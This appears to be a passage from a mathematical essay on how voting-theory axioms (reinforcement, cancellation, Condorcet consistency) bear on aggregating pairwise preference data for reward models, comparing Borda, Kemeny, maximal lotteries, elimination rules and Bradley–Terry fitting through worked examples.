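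The proof that the rule ignores cycles does not use faithfulness, so an analyst who wants to keep the cycles has to give up one of the assumptions it does use.

### Giving up an assumption

Young's original theorem starts with annotators' complete rankings instead of margins, and neutrality and reinforcement then allow many more rules. Young and Levenglick report that a rule for choosing winners treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and satisfies reinforcement exactly when it is a scoring rule. A scoring rule awards points for each place in a ranking and may use further sets of points to break ties. One example is plurality voting, which gives one point for first place and none for the rest.

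Young added the cancellation axiom to single out the Borda count. It requires a complete tie whenever every pair of responses ties. Goto and Nakada give an example in which plurality violates cancellation. Two voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *c*, *b*, *a*, one ranks *b*, *a*, *c* and one ranks *c*, *a*, *b*. Each ranking is paired with its reverse, so all the margins are zero, but plurality elects *c* because it has 3 first places, while *a* has 2 and *b* has 1.

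Cancellation and reinforcement together imply that a rule's result depends only on the margins. Suppose groups A and B have the same margins, and group C consists of A's rankings reversed. Merging C with either A or B gives a complete tie. Merging all three groups is therefore the same as adding a complete tie to A, and also the same as adding one to B. Adding a complete tie doesn't change a group's result, so A and B must have the same result. This argument simplifies a lemma that Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, attribute to Young.

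Plurality cannot be applied to a dataset that contains only pooled pairwise choices, because first places cannot be counted. But the dataset may still record how often each pair was compared, as well as the margins. Suppose annotators compare A with B a hundred times and C with D twice, and both contests are tied. Ranking the responses by total wins puts A and B, with 50 wins each, ahead of C and D, with one each. This rule is neutral and satisfies reinforcement, but it violates cancellation because it rewards responses for appearing more often. If every pair is compared equally often and every contest is tied, all responses have the same number of wins, and neutrality alone forces them to tie in the ranking. If some pairs are compared more often than others, cancellation has to be assumed separately.

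Brandl and Peters show that the theorem fails without neutrality. Their rule doubles the margin of one chosen pair before calculating the Borda scores. In a pure cycle where red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each by 1, doubling blue's margin over red gives scores of −1 for red, 0 for green and 1 for blue. The cycle now affects the ranking only because the rule treats one pair differently from the others.

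Developers who keep only the majority's choice for each pair may, without realising it, apply a rule that violates reinforcement. This rule, a version of Copeland's, ranks responses by their majority wins minus their majority losses. It ignores the size of the margins, so it puts red first for the ten annotators, makes all three colours tie for the fifteen, and puts blue first when the groups merge.

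Reinforcement also has to apply pair by pair to a rule that returns one ranking. A weaker version would only require that when the rule gives two groups the same ranking, it also gives that ranking to the merged group. The Baldwin rule, which repeatedly removes the response with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the scores of the rest, satisfies the weaker version, but its ranking can still depend on cycles. For the twenty-five annotators, it removes green first and then ranks blue above red, because blue wins the remaining vote. For the ten annotators alone, it ranks red above blue. Goto and Nakada prove that no rule in the wider family of Borda elimination rules satisfies the pair-by-pair version.

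The proof also depends on the kind of result the rule returns. If a rule may return several strict rankings as equally good, it can return *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* for a cycle without making *x*, *y* and *z* tie within any of them. By neutrality, it must then return *yxz*, *xzy* and *zyx* for the reverse cycle. The two sets share no ranking, so reinforcement does not apply when the groups merge. Kemeny's rule, discussed in the next section, relies on this.

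### Deriving the tie or assuming it

Reinforcement came into use in the early 1970s. John Smith used a pair-by-pair version in 1973 to characterize scoring rules that return rankings, and Young independently used the version for winners a year later. Young's theorem shows that cycles have no effect, because its cancellation axiom rules out every scoring rule except the Borda count. Smith's theorem does not show this because it covers all scoring rules.

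Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, extended Young's result in a way that suits preference data, by letting each person choose between every pair even if those choices form a cycle. They compare such a person to one round of a sports tournament, whose results can also form a cycle. Faithfulness would make little sense here, because a person whose choices form a cycle has no ranking for the rule to match. They replaced it with a monotonicity axiom. If A ranks at least as high as B and one person switches from preferring a third response C over A to preferring A over C, then A must rank strictly above B.

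Their theorem therefore covers annotators who judge pairs one at a time and contradict themselves. Under its axioms, a cycle from one confused person and a cycle from three people with firm but different rankings both result in a tie.

Denis Bouyssou's 1992 characterization includes an axiom called independence of circuits, which requires that adding the same amount to every comparison around a closed loop leaves the ranking unchanged. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) lists it with neutrality and a strong form of monotonicity as the axioms that single out the Borda ranking. Bouyssou's result doesn't use a reinforcement axiom, so it applies to a single table of numbers without imagining that groups merge. But it is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that cycles should be ignored, because one of its axioms already requires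 ignoring them.

*Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (2026) uses a similar assumption. Its version of cancellation requires a complete tie whenever all the Borda scores are zero, even if the margins are not. This assumes that a pure cycle produces a tie, which is the point in dispute. Goto and Nakada assume a tie only when all the margins are zero, and derive the rest much as in the proof above. They also need only a weaker form of reinforcement, which applies to the group of responses at the bottom of the ranking. They conclude that cycles cannot affect which responses an elimination rule removes in the current round, though cycles may affect later rounds.

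Other researchers have changed the kind of input or output. Conal Duddy, Ashley Piggins and William Zwicker studied voters who only approve or disapprove of each option. According to Brandl and Peters, the three showed in 2016 that neutrality, cancellation, faithfulness and a version of Smith's axiom characterize the "mean rule". This rule approves options with above-average support, rejects those below average and leaves those at the average tied.

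Approval votes never create a cyclic component. If a voter approves of A and B but not C, then A and B each beat C by 1 and tie with each other. These margins are the differences between scores of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With many voters, the pooled margins are still differences between scores, because each response's scores can be added across voters. A developer who collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for every response therefore has no cycles to discard, although pairwise choices by the same people might have contained some.

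Brandl and Peters start with rankings instead and divide the options into two groups, those with above-average Borda scores and those with below-average scores. Any such division puts at least two of the three members of a cycle in the same group. Swapping those two reverses the cycle without changing the division, and merging the cycle with its reverse then shows that every division is equally good. To characterize the full rule, though not to show that it ignores cycles, Brandl and Peters need an assumption stronger than cancellation, which is that an option that ties with every other option can go in either group.

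### Should merged batches obey reinforcement?

Young and Levenglick justify reinforcement by imagining two committees that meet separately and reach the same conclusion. If the committees then meet together, they should reach it again. The same argument seems to apply to batches of annotations. If response A beats response B in two batches, a developer would be surprised to find B ahead after merging the batches.

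The argument for reinforcement is convincing when both batches have a clear and similar result, but in that case reinforcement hardly restricts the choice of rule. Two large random samples from the same group of annotators will have similar margins, up to scale, so most rules will give the same result for each sample and for the two combined. Reinforcement makes a difference when the batches disagree in some respect, and the proof uses an extreme case in which one batch is a pure cycle.

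In the colour example, reinforcement requires the analyst to treat the fifteen annotators as if they had abstained. A three-way tie is fair for them while all three colours are available, but ten of the fifteen still prefer blue to red. If the developer withdraws green, perhaps because it contains a factual error, the choice is between blue and red, and 14 of the 25 annotators prefer blue. Goto and Nakada make the same point about elimination rules, where a group that doesn't affect the scores of the full set can matter once one option has gone.

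Supporters of the Borda count can reply that where people rank green is evidence of how strongly they prefer red or blue. In the original five-person example, the two people who prefer red to blue both rank green in between, while the three who prefer blue to red rank blue directly above red, so perhaps the two have the stronger preference. Maskin defends this kind of reasoning in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Kenneth Arrow's condition requires the order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to the strength of preferences, and he shows that a weaker condition, together with other common axioms, again singles out the Borda count.

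This defence is weaker for reward modelling than for elections. The responses that fall between red and blue are there because a language model happened to generate them. If it had generated several close variants of green, the two people who prefer red would appear to prefer it much more strongly, even though nobody's opinion of red or blue would have changed.

The case against reinforcement is stronger when comparisons are uneven. Suppose annotators compare A with C and C with B, but never A with B. The table shows the number of wins for the first response in each pair and the order HodgeRank assigns.

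| | A against C | C against B | HodgeRank order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 9 of 10 | 20 of 100 | A, B, C |
| Second batch | 20 of 100 | 9 of 10 | C, A, B |
| Merged | 29 of 110 | 29 of 110 | B, C, A |

A ranks above B in both batches and below B in the merged data. There are no cycles here, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the same three orders. In each batch, A's lead over B depends on a contest with only ten comparisons. Merging the batches adds a hundred comparisons that went the other way to those ten. The reversal resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the total.

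The analyst could restore reinforcement by ranking the responses by wins minus losses. Bubboloni and Gori's theorem also covers uneven tables, so neutrality, reinforcement and cancellation permit only this ranking, its reverse or a complete tie. But ranking by wins minus losses rewards a response for facing weak opponents, the fault that HodgeRank was designed to correct. When some pairs have many more comparisons than others, adjusting for opponents matters more than satisfying reinforcement, so the theorem is little reason to discard a cycle.

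## Rules that keep the cycles, and the dispute over cancelling them

In the colour example, blue beats both other colours by majority. An analyst who thinks blue should therefore win can get around the theorem with several rules. Kemeny's rule returns whole rankings, a maximal lottery gives each response a probability, and the Baldwin and Nanson rules remove weak responses and recalculate the scores. All four pick the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so they put blue first where the Borda count puts red first. The theorem's proof fails at a different step for each rule, so each gives up a different guarantee.

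### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. The five people in the colour example cast 15 votes. The ranking blue, red, green agrees with 11 of them: five for red over green, three for blue over red and three for blue over green. The Borda ranking, red, blue, green, agrees with 10, and no other ranking agrees with more than 9.

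Risse (2005) points out in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* that two other ideas lead to the same choice. Kemeny's ranking is a compromise, because it has the smallest total distance from the annotators' own rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. It is also an estimate of the correct order. If every vote is an independent guess about that order and is right more than half the time, Kemeny's ranking makes the recorded votes most probable.

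*Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) describes a shortcut for ranking three responses in a majority cycle, which is to reverse the majority with the smallest margin. In the earlier seven-person example, blue beats red by 3, red beats green by 3, and green beats blue by 1, so reversing green's win over blue gives the ranking blue, red, green.

In a perfectly balanced cycle all the margins are equal, so Kemeny's rule returns all three rankings in the cycle as tied. A cycle and its reverse share no ranking, so reinforcement does not apply when they merge, which is the exception mentioned in the previous section.

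When two groups share a best ranking, Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement exactly. The number of votes that agree with a ranking adds up when groups merge, so a ranking that is best for both groups is best for the merged group, and any ranking that is not best for both has fewer votes agreeing with it. Young and Levenglick proved that strong forms of reinforcement and Condorcet's principle single out Kemeny's rule among rules that return sets of rankings. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) compare this result with their own in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*.

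But this guarantee covers only whole rankings. Take the ten and fifteen annotators from the previous section. The ten give the ranking red, blue, green. The fifteen form a balanced cycle, and one of their three best rankings also puts red first. Merged, the twenty-five give blue, red, green. A developer who needs only the top response would see red first, or tied for first, in both batches, but blue first in the total. Reinforcement therefore still conflicts with electing Condorcet winners when only the winner matters. Brandl and Brandt (2026) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, with three candidates, this conflict already arises among electorates of at most nine voters, and that no smaller limit is enough.

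Finding the ranking that Kemeny's rule selects is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of responses. This hardly matters for the responses to one prompt, since a computer can check all 362,880 possible rankings of nine responses, but it does matter for a single ranking of hundreds of items. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved that, if every pair has the same number of votes, ordering the items by total wins contradicts at most five times as many votes as the best ranking does.

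Ordering by total wins is the Borda count, so Borda is an approximation to Kemeny's rule that takes little computation. In the colour example, Borda's ranking contradicts 5 votes and Kemeny's contradicts 4. This is far better than the guarantee, but Borda still picks a different winner from Kemeny's rule. An analyst who adopts Kemeny's rule because it elects Condorcet winners can't rely on Borda to elect them.

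### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability so that no other choice, fixed or random, beats it on average. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of response *i* and *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the margin of *i* over *j*, the condition is

$$\sum_i p_i\,y_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } j.$$

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists, and linear programming can find one quickly. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1.

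A balanced cycle works like rock, paper, scissors. Someone who always plays rock loses to an opponent who plays paper, but someone who plays each with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. The maximal lottery for a balanced cycle therefore picks each response with probability 1/3.

When the margins around a three-response cycle differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the seven people, this gives blue and green 3/7 each and red 1/7. The expected margin against each response is then zero. Against red, for example, blue contributes 3/7 × 3 and green contributes 3/7 × (−3), which cancel.

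The lottery protects against being beaten, so a developer should not read its probabilities as measures of quality. Green has the lowest Borda score of the three, yet it is as likely as blue and three times as likely as red. If red's margin over green rose from 3 to 5 and nothing else changed, red's probability would fall to 1/9 and blue's would rise to 5/9, because the lottery would need more blue to avoid losing to red.

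Maximal lotteries satisfy a weaker axiom than reinforcement, which Brandl, Brandt and Seedig call population-consistency. Write *f*(*X*) for the set of lotteries that the rule accepts for group *X*. The axiom requires

$$f(X) \cap f(Y) \subseteq f(X + Y).$$

Any lottery that both groups accept must remain acceptable when the groups merge, but other lotteries may become acceptable too. Reinforcement would rule out these additional lotteries whenever there is at least one lottery that both groups accept.

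The proof fails where it merges a cycle with its reverse. In each group alone, only the even lottery is maximal. After the merger all margins are zero, so every lottery is maximal. Reinforcement would then require every lottery to be selected for the cycle alone too, making it a complete tie. The weaker axiom requires only that the even lottery still be selected after the merger, and it is. As Brandl and colleagues note, the two axioms give different results only when the merged group has more than one maximal lottery, which never happens with an odd number of annotators.

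Brandl and colleagues observe that Young and Levenglick's impossibility proof still works with the weaker axiom if the rule returns a set of winners instead of probabilities. The example of the twenty-five annotators shows why. If the fifteen produce a three-way tie, red is among their winners and also wins for the ten, so red must be among the winners for all twenty-five. With lotteries, the ten accept only "red for certain" and the fifteen accept only the even lottery. No lottery is acceptable to both groups, so the rule can choose blue for the merged group.

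The other main argument for maximal lotteries concerns clones, which are responses that every annotator ranks next to each other. Composition-consistency requires that a group of clones together receive the probability that one of them would receive alone, divided as it would be if they were the only responses. The Borda count violates this. Suppose the language model generates a second blue that all five people rank directly below the first. Blue's Borda score rises from 2 to 7 and red's falls from 4 to 3, so adding an inferior copy makes blue the winner. The maximal lottery chooses blue with or without the copy. Samples from one language model are often near-duplicates, so this advantage matters more for reward modelling than for most elections.

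Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, under mild conditions such as continuity. They described an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt have since extended the theorem to ordinary electorates with a finite number of voters. Both versions assume infinitely many possible alternatives, and Brandl and Brandt show that no finite number is enough. That assumption is natural for responses that a language model can generate, though odd for an election.

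The drawbacks are that there is no ranking and that the result is sometimes random. How much randomness there is depends on how often majority cycles occur. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations in which, with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of being chosen. They accept that lotteries would be controversial in a national election and find them better suited to frequent, low-stakes choices, such as which song an internet radio station plays next. A language model's choice of response is more like choosing a song than holding a national election. A later section covers how to train a model towards such a lottery.

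### Baldwin and Nanson

In each round, the Baldwin rule removes only the response with the lowest Borda score. The Nanson rule removes every response whose net score is zero or less, and a "strict" variant removes only those below zero. Responses that last longer rank higher.

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin in every contest, so its net score is positive in every round. The scores sum to zero, so a positive score is never the lowest. Therefore, none of these rules can remove a Condorcet winner while it has rivals left.

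In the colour example, all three rules first remove green, whose score is −6. Each remaining option's new score is its old score minus its margins over the removed options. Red's margin over green was 5, so its score drops from 4 to −1. Blue's score drops from 2 to 1, so blue wins.

The cyclic component has no effect on the first round, but it does affect the second. In the first round, red's cyclic gain against green offsets its cyclic loss against blue. Eliminating green removes that gain but leaves the loss.

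The proof works here until nearly the end. Every table with zero scores, including a balanced cycle, gives a complete tie. The proof then fails at the claim that adding voters who produce a complete tie changes nothing. Goto and Nakada demonstrate this with six voters whose scores for *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, 2 and −4. After *c* is eliminated, *a* beats *b* by 2. Twelve more voters form a balanced cycle in which *b* beats *a* by 4. The scores for all eighteen are still 2, 2 and −4, so *c* is still eliminated first, but *b* now beats *a* by 2.

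The rules can also pick different winners when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats C by 3, C beats B by 1, and B beats A by 1. The scores are 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. Baldwin removes only C, and B then beats A. Nanson removes B and C together, so A wins. An analyst who chooses this family must also decide how many responses to remove at a time, and can't use the case for Condorcet winners to make that decision.

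| Rule | Five people | Seven people, with a majority cycle | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | red, blue, green | blue, red, green | It holds |
| Kemeny | blue, red, green | blue, red, green | A cycle and its reverse share no ranking |
| Maximal lottery | blue for certain | blue 3/7, green 3/7, red 1/7 | Merging a cycle with its reverse allows new results |
| Baldwin | blue, red, green | blue, red, green | Adding a complete tie can change the result |
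| Nanson | blue, red, green | blue, then red and green level | Adding a complete tie can change the result |

### Saari's case for cancelling

The mathematician Donald Saari thinks the analyst should want the cycles to disappear. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB respectively, each candidate comes first once, second once and last once. No candidate has an advantage, so Saari argues that the three votes should cancel.

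If the cycles don't cancel, voters who seem to favour nobody can decide who wins. In one of his examples, nine of the eighteen voters make up three balanced cycles.

| Ranking | All eighteen | In the balanced cycles | Remaining nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ACB | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| BAC | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| BCA | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CBA | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Among all eighteen voters, B beats both A and C by 10 votes to 8, so B is the Condorcet winner. Without the balanced cycles, A beats B by 5 to 4 and C by 8 to 1, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are 8 for A, 4 for B and −12 for C in both cases. The margins among all eighteen are twice those in the colour example, with A as red, B as blue and C as green, so Saari would say that red should win there.

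Saari proves that, with three candidates, every difference between the Borda ranking and the pairwise majorities comes from the cyclic component. He concludes that whenever the two disagree, the majorities are wrong and the Condorcet winner is suspect. Unlike the theorem, this conclusion depends on the argument that balanced cycles ought to cancel.

That argument goes from "these voters are tied" to "these voters make no difference when they join others". Everyone in the dispute can accept the tie. Kemeny's rule puts each candidate first in one of its three rankings, the maximal lottery gives each the same probability, and the elimination rules declare a complete tie. With two candidates, the second claim follows from the first, because one vote each way leaves the only contest unchanged. With three candidates, a balanced cycle is even overall, but every pairwise contest has a winner, so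 adding one changes the margins. Saari needs something like reinforcement to get from the tie to the cancellation, and the rules above differ from Borda precisely in how they weaken it.

Saari also argues that pairwise votes cannot reveal whether the voters have consistent rankings. Suppose three voters produce a two-to-one majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. They may be the three consistent voters above, but there are four other possibilities. In three of them, two voters have opposite rankings and the third prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the fourth, all three voters have cyclic preferences, two in that direction and one in the reverse. In all four, once opposite voters cancel, a single cyclic voter is left, and a cycle fairly represents that voter's preferences. Saari infers that majority voting responds to irrational voters who do not exist, and so discards the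 assumption that people have consistent preferences.

The count of four against one is weak evidence because it shows only how many combinations are possible, not how often each occurs. If every annotator submitted a ranking, the analyst knows that the other four combinations did not occur.

### The majority's side

In his 2005 reply to Saari, the philosopher Mathias Risse defends Kemeny's rule, which he calls the "Condorcet Proposal". He claims only that it is as reasonable as the Borda count.

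Risse accepts that two voters with opposite rankings should cancel, because removing them takes one vote from each side of every contest. He extends this to any group whose votes are even on every pair, and both Kemeny and Borda satisfy this extended condition. But the votes in a balanced cycle are uneven on every pair. Removing the three voters who rank CBA, ACB and BAC takes two votes from "B over A" and only one from "A over B", and the other two contests also lose votes two to one. Anyone who thinks a vote should find the ranking with the most support in pairwise contests will see this as discarding evidence.

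Supporters of Borda can answer that the purpose is to measure each candidate's standing across all the rankings, and that removing a balanced cycle leaves this unchanged. Risse agrees that standing is unchanged, but argues that the choice between the two purposes comes first, so cancellation cannot be a neutral premise for deriving Borda. He seems to be right. Saari's theorem identifies exactly where the two sides disagree, but it cannot settle the dispute.

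Risse also questions the claim that no candidate has an advantage. The claim appeals to fairness between candidates, and he is puzzled that this should determine which voters an analyst can leave out. The objection is stronger in reward modelling. Candidates in an election may have a claim to fair treatment, and so might the people who judged a language model's responses, but the responses themselves have none.

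Risse replies that Saari's argument about rationality cannot favour Borda. If voters have rankings, there are no irrational voters to worry about. If voters have cyclic preferences, Kemeny's rule may go wrong by imposing a ranking, but the Borda count cannot be used because it needs rankings from voters. Anyone worried about cyclic voters could ask people for rankings.

Saari replied in *Which is better* (2006) that a candidate's Borda score is the sum of its pairwise results, so the count works for people with cyclic preferences and cancels the cycles to leave a tie. He added that he and Katri Sieberg had used this in a study of engineering decisions, where cyclic data occur. This refutes Risse's claim that the Borda count is undefined for voters with cyclic preferences. Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem had already covered such voters.

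However, the reply weakens Saari's own argument about rationality. If the Borda count needs only pairwise results, it can't distinguish consistent voters from cyclic ones either. It returns a tie for all five possible groups of three, although Saari holds that a cycle is the natural outcome for four of them. Majority voting and Borda use the same information but rest on opposite assumptions about where it came from. Borda's assumption is correct when annotators submit full rankings, but then the analyst knows this independently, and neither assumption is safe when annotators judge isolated pairs.

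Saari also objects that Kemeny's rule is unstable, because one voter among 17,001 can move a candidate from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Risse replies that small changes can always matter in close majority votes. More tellingly, Borda can be unstable in the same way. If one person who ranks A, B, C joins a perfectly balanced cycle of any number of voters, Kemeny and Borda both return that person's ranking. If that person ranks B, C, A instead, A falls from top to bottom under both. The Borda scores would at least show how close the result was, which is a reason to publish scores alongside any ranking.

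Risse and Saari also disagree about what counts as a successful objection. Risse maintains that an odd result or a violated axiom is not enough on its own to reject a rule, because the rule's defenders may have good reasons to accept that consequence. In *Which is better*, Saari worries that Risse's use of "reasonable" has little substance. He points out that Risse welcomes the argument that the many outcomes approval voting permits are all acceptable, even though these might include a candidate who loses to every other. The complaint is partly fair, because if defenders can excuse any consequence they are willing to accept, very few rules will fail. But it doesn't make the cancellation argument persuasive, because that argument assumes a purpose that the other side rejects.

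### Reasons that do not depend on cancelling

*Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) gives a more practical argument for choosing the Condorcet winner: if a group picks anyone else, a majority can agree on one particular replacement. Developers can face a similar problem when they compare two versions of a model directly. If a reward model steers the language model to red, and the developer then shows the five people red beside blue, three of them will prefer blue. A rule that elects Condorcet winners avoids this outcome whenever it can be avoided.

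Borda also has support that doesn't depend on accepting that cycles cancel. Maskin's condition, which allows a rule to depend on how many options lie between two others, singles out the Borda count even when every voter has one of the three rankings in a single cycle, provided that all voters count equally. Gendler (2024), in *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs*, starts from this result and studies weaker forms of equality between voters. The result covers the five people in the colour example, who have only rankings of this kind. It does rest on the assumption, doubted earlier, that the options in between reveal strength of preference.

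*The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a recent swing towards Borda and gives much of the credit to Saari. It lists among Borda's merits that a Condorcet winner always ranks above a candidate who loses every pairwise contest. This follows because the Condorcet winner's net score is positive and the loser's is negative. It is an advantage over plurality voting but not over the rules in this section, which put the Condorcet winner first.

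The rules that keep the cycles cannot protect a minority. Baharad and Nitzan (2010), in *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach*, note that under any rule that elects Condorcet winners, a bare majority decides the outcome and the minority's preferences have no effect. Borda reduces this problem but sometimes overrules the majority. Three of the five people put blue first, so blue wins under all four rules that keep the cycles, even though the other two people put it last. Since nobody puts red last, a developer who would rather give everyone an acceptable response than give most people their favourite has a good reason to choose red, even if the cyclic votes are entirely genuine.

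## Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward when all pairs are compared equally

Developers who train a Bradley–Terry reward model usually choose between red and blue without noticing. If annotators compare every pair equally often, and training can give each response any reward, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda score and so puts red first. This holds even if the annotators' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and for almost any table of choices, however many cycles it contains. The proof is a few lines long.

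### Matching each response's wins

Suppose there are so many comparisons that the developer knows *p<sub>ij</sub>*, the exact share of annotators who prefer *i* to *j*. Write *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>) for the logistic function, so that the model's prediction for that share is *σ*(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*). The training loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i<j}\Big[p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+p_{ji}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big].$$

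Now raise *r<sub>i</sub>* slightly and look at the term for one opponent *j*. The slope of −log *σ*(*t*) is −(1 − *σ*(*t*)). The annotators who prefer *i* therefore contribute −*p<sub>ij</sub>*(1 − *σ*) to the slope of the loss, and those who prefer *j* contribute (1 − *p<sub>ij</sub>*)*σ*. These add up to *σ* − *p<sub>ij</sub>*, the predicted share minus the observed one. At the minimum the slopes cancel for every response:

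$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}.$$

The left-hand side is the wins the model predicts for the response, and the right-hand side is its observed wins, counted as the share of votes it takes from each opponent. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call the equality of the two the retrodictive criterion. They cite a defence of it from sport, that a team can hardly argue from the results alone that it should have won more games than it did. They add that this defence overlooks the luck in a finite set of results. Luck has no effect here as long as we assume unlimited comparisons.

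Halpern and colleagues get from wins to a ranking by using a function that is the same for every response. Let *f*(*t*) be the sum of *σ*(*t* − *r<sub>j</sub>*) over all responses *j*. Comparing *i* with itself adds a half, so *f*(*r<sub>i</sub>*) equals the wins of *i* plus a half. Since *f* always rises with *t*, a response with more wins has a higher reward, and responses with equal wins have equal rewards. The resulting ranking is the Borda order, because a response's wins are its Borda points divided by the number of annotators.

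Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who was rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that choices follow the formula, which rules out misspecification. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in close to its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied this link to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which studies what happens when choices depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the annotator is.

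The equivalence depends on the logistic curve, because that is the only curve for which the slope reduces to predicted minus observed. Hamilton and colleagues present a 1963 result by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber that makes this precise. If each comparison is an independent draw whose odds depend on the two responses' strengths, and the win totals contain all the information in the data about those strengths, then the model must be Bradley–Terry. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve, usually gives a very similar fit but may not follow the Borda order exactly.

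### The residual is a circulation

The residuals are the observed shares minus the predicted ones. By the matching condition, they sum to zero at every response, as the cyclic component of the margins does. The residuals therefore form a pure circulation, and better scores could not account for any part of it.

It also works in the other direction. Take any circulation *c<sub>ij</sub>* and add it to the observed shares, keeping them all between 0 and 1. Since log *σ*(*t*) − log *σ*(−*t*) = *t*, the loss changes by

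$$-\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\,(r_i-r_j)=0.$$

The sum is zero because score differences and circulations are orthogonal, as explained earlier. In the simplest case, which Hamilton and colleagues describe, reversing one win each for A over B, B over C and C over A leaves every response with the same number of wins, so the fit does not change.

The equation holds for every set of rewards, so the two tables give the same loss function, and gradient descent would follow the same path on both. A developer watching the loss therefore can't tell a dataset with a strong cycle from one without. The cycle shows up only when someone compares predicted and observed shares pair by pair.

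Many tables have the same win totals, and fitting the model produces one of them. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, explain which one with an argument they learned from a 1988 paper by Harry Joe. Among all tables with the given totals, the Bradley–Terry table has the highest entropy, so its individual results are as unpredictable as the totals allow. On this view, the cycle disappears because the fitted table contains no information about who beat whom beyond what the totals require. That is a sensible default for someone who has only the totals, but the developer has the whole table.

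### The fitted rewards for the colours

In the colour example, everyone prefers red to green, and 60 per cent prefer blue to each of the others. Red's win rates sum to 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, blue's to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and green's to 0 + 0.4 = 0.4.

Aldous and Kolesnik have no explicit formula for turning win totals into rewards, but three responses leave only one unknown. Let *w* be the predicted share who prefer red to blue. To match the totals, the model must predict 1.4 − *w* for red over green and *w* + 0.2 for blue over green. The log-odds of red over blue and of blue over green must also add up to the log-odds of red over green. Solving this numerically gives *w* ≈ 0.576. With green at 0, the rewards are about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue.

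| Pair | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Linear split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| Green over blue | 40% | 22.4% | 23.3% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42.4% | 43.3% |

The model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 per cent do. Every observed share in the table exceeds the Bradley–Terry prediction by 0.176, which is the circulation from red to green to blue and back to red.

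The last column converts the score component of the margins into shares. These shares also match all the win totals, so both methods give tables from the same family, in which each table has its own value of *w*. The linear split uses the value at which the margins around the triangle sum to zero, and Bradley–Terry uses the value at which the log-odds sum to zero. The linear residual is slightly smaller, at 0.167, because the linear split minimises squared error. But the linear split can predict impossible shares. For a single annotator who ranks A, B, C, its score component implies that 117 per cent prefer A to C.

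The fit also changes how likely a cycle is. Suppose we draw three people at random, with replacement, and ask each about a different pair. Their answers have a 1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent, chance of forming the cycle red over green, green over blue, blue over red, and no chance of forming the reverse cycle. The fitted model gives each cycle a 7.8 per cent chance. The two chances must be equal in the model because the Bradley–Terry assumption is equivalent to both directions around every triangle being equally likely.

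The misfit raises the average training loss per comparison to 0.560, against 0.449 for a model that predicts every observed share exactly and 0.693 for one that always predicts even odds. The fitted rewards thus achieve about 55 per cent of the possible improvement over even odds, leaving a gap of 0.111. Dong and colleagues use the term "agreement cost" for loss that comes from preferences no scalar reward can reproduce. When every response has its own free reward, the agreement cost accounts for the whole gap, and more data or a bigger network would not reduce it.

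When opinion on every pair is close to evenly divided, the Bradley–Terry rewards are approximately the linear scores multiplied by a constant, because the logistic curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/4 near zero. For the colours, this approximation gives 1.33 for red and 1.07 for blue, about 14 per cent too low. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, near even division, the Bradley–Terry solution is also approximately the set of score differences closest to the observed log-odds.

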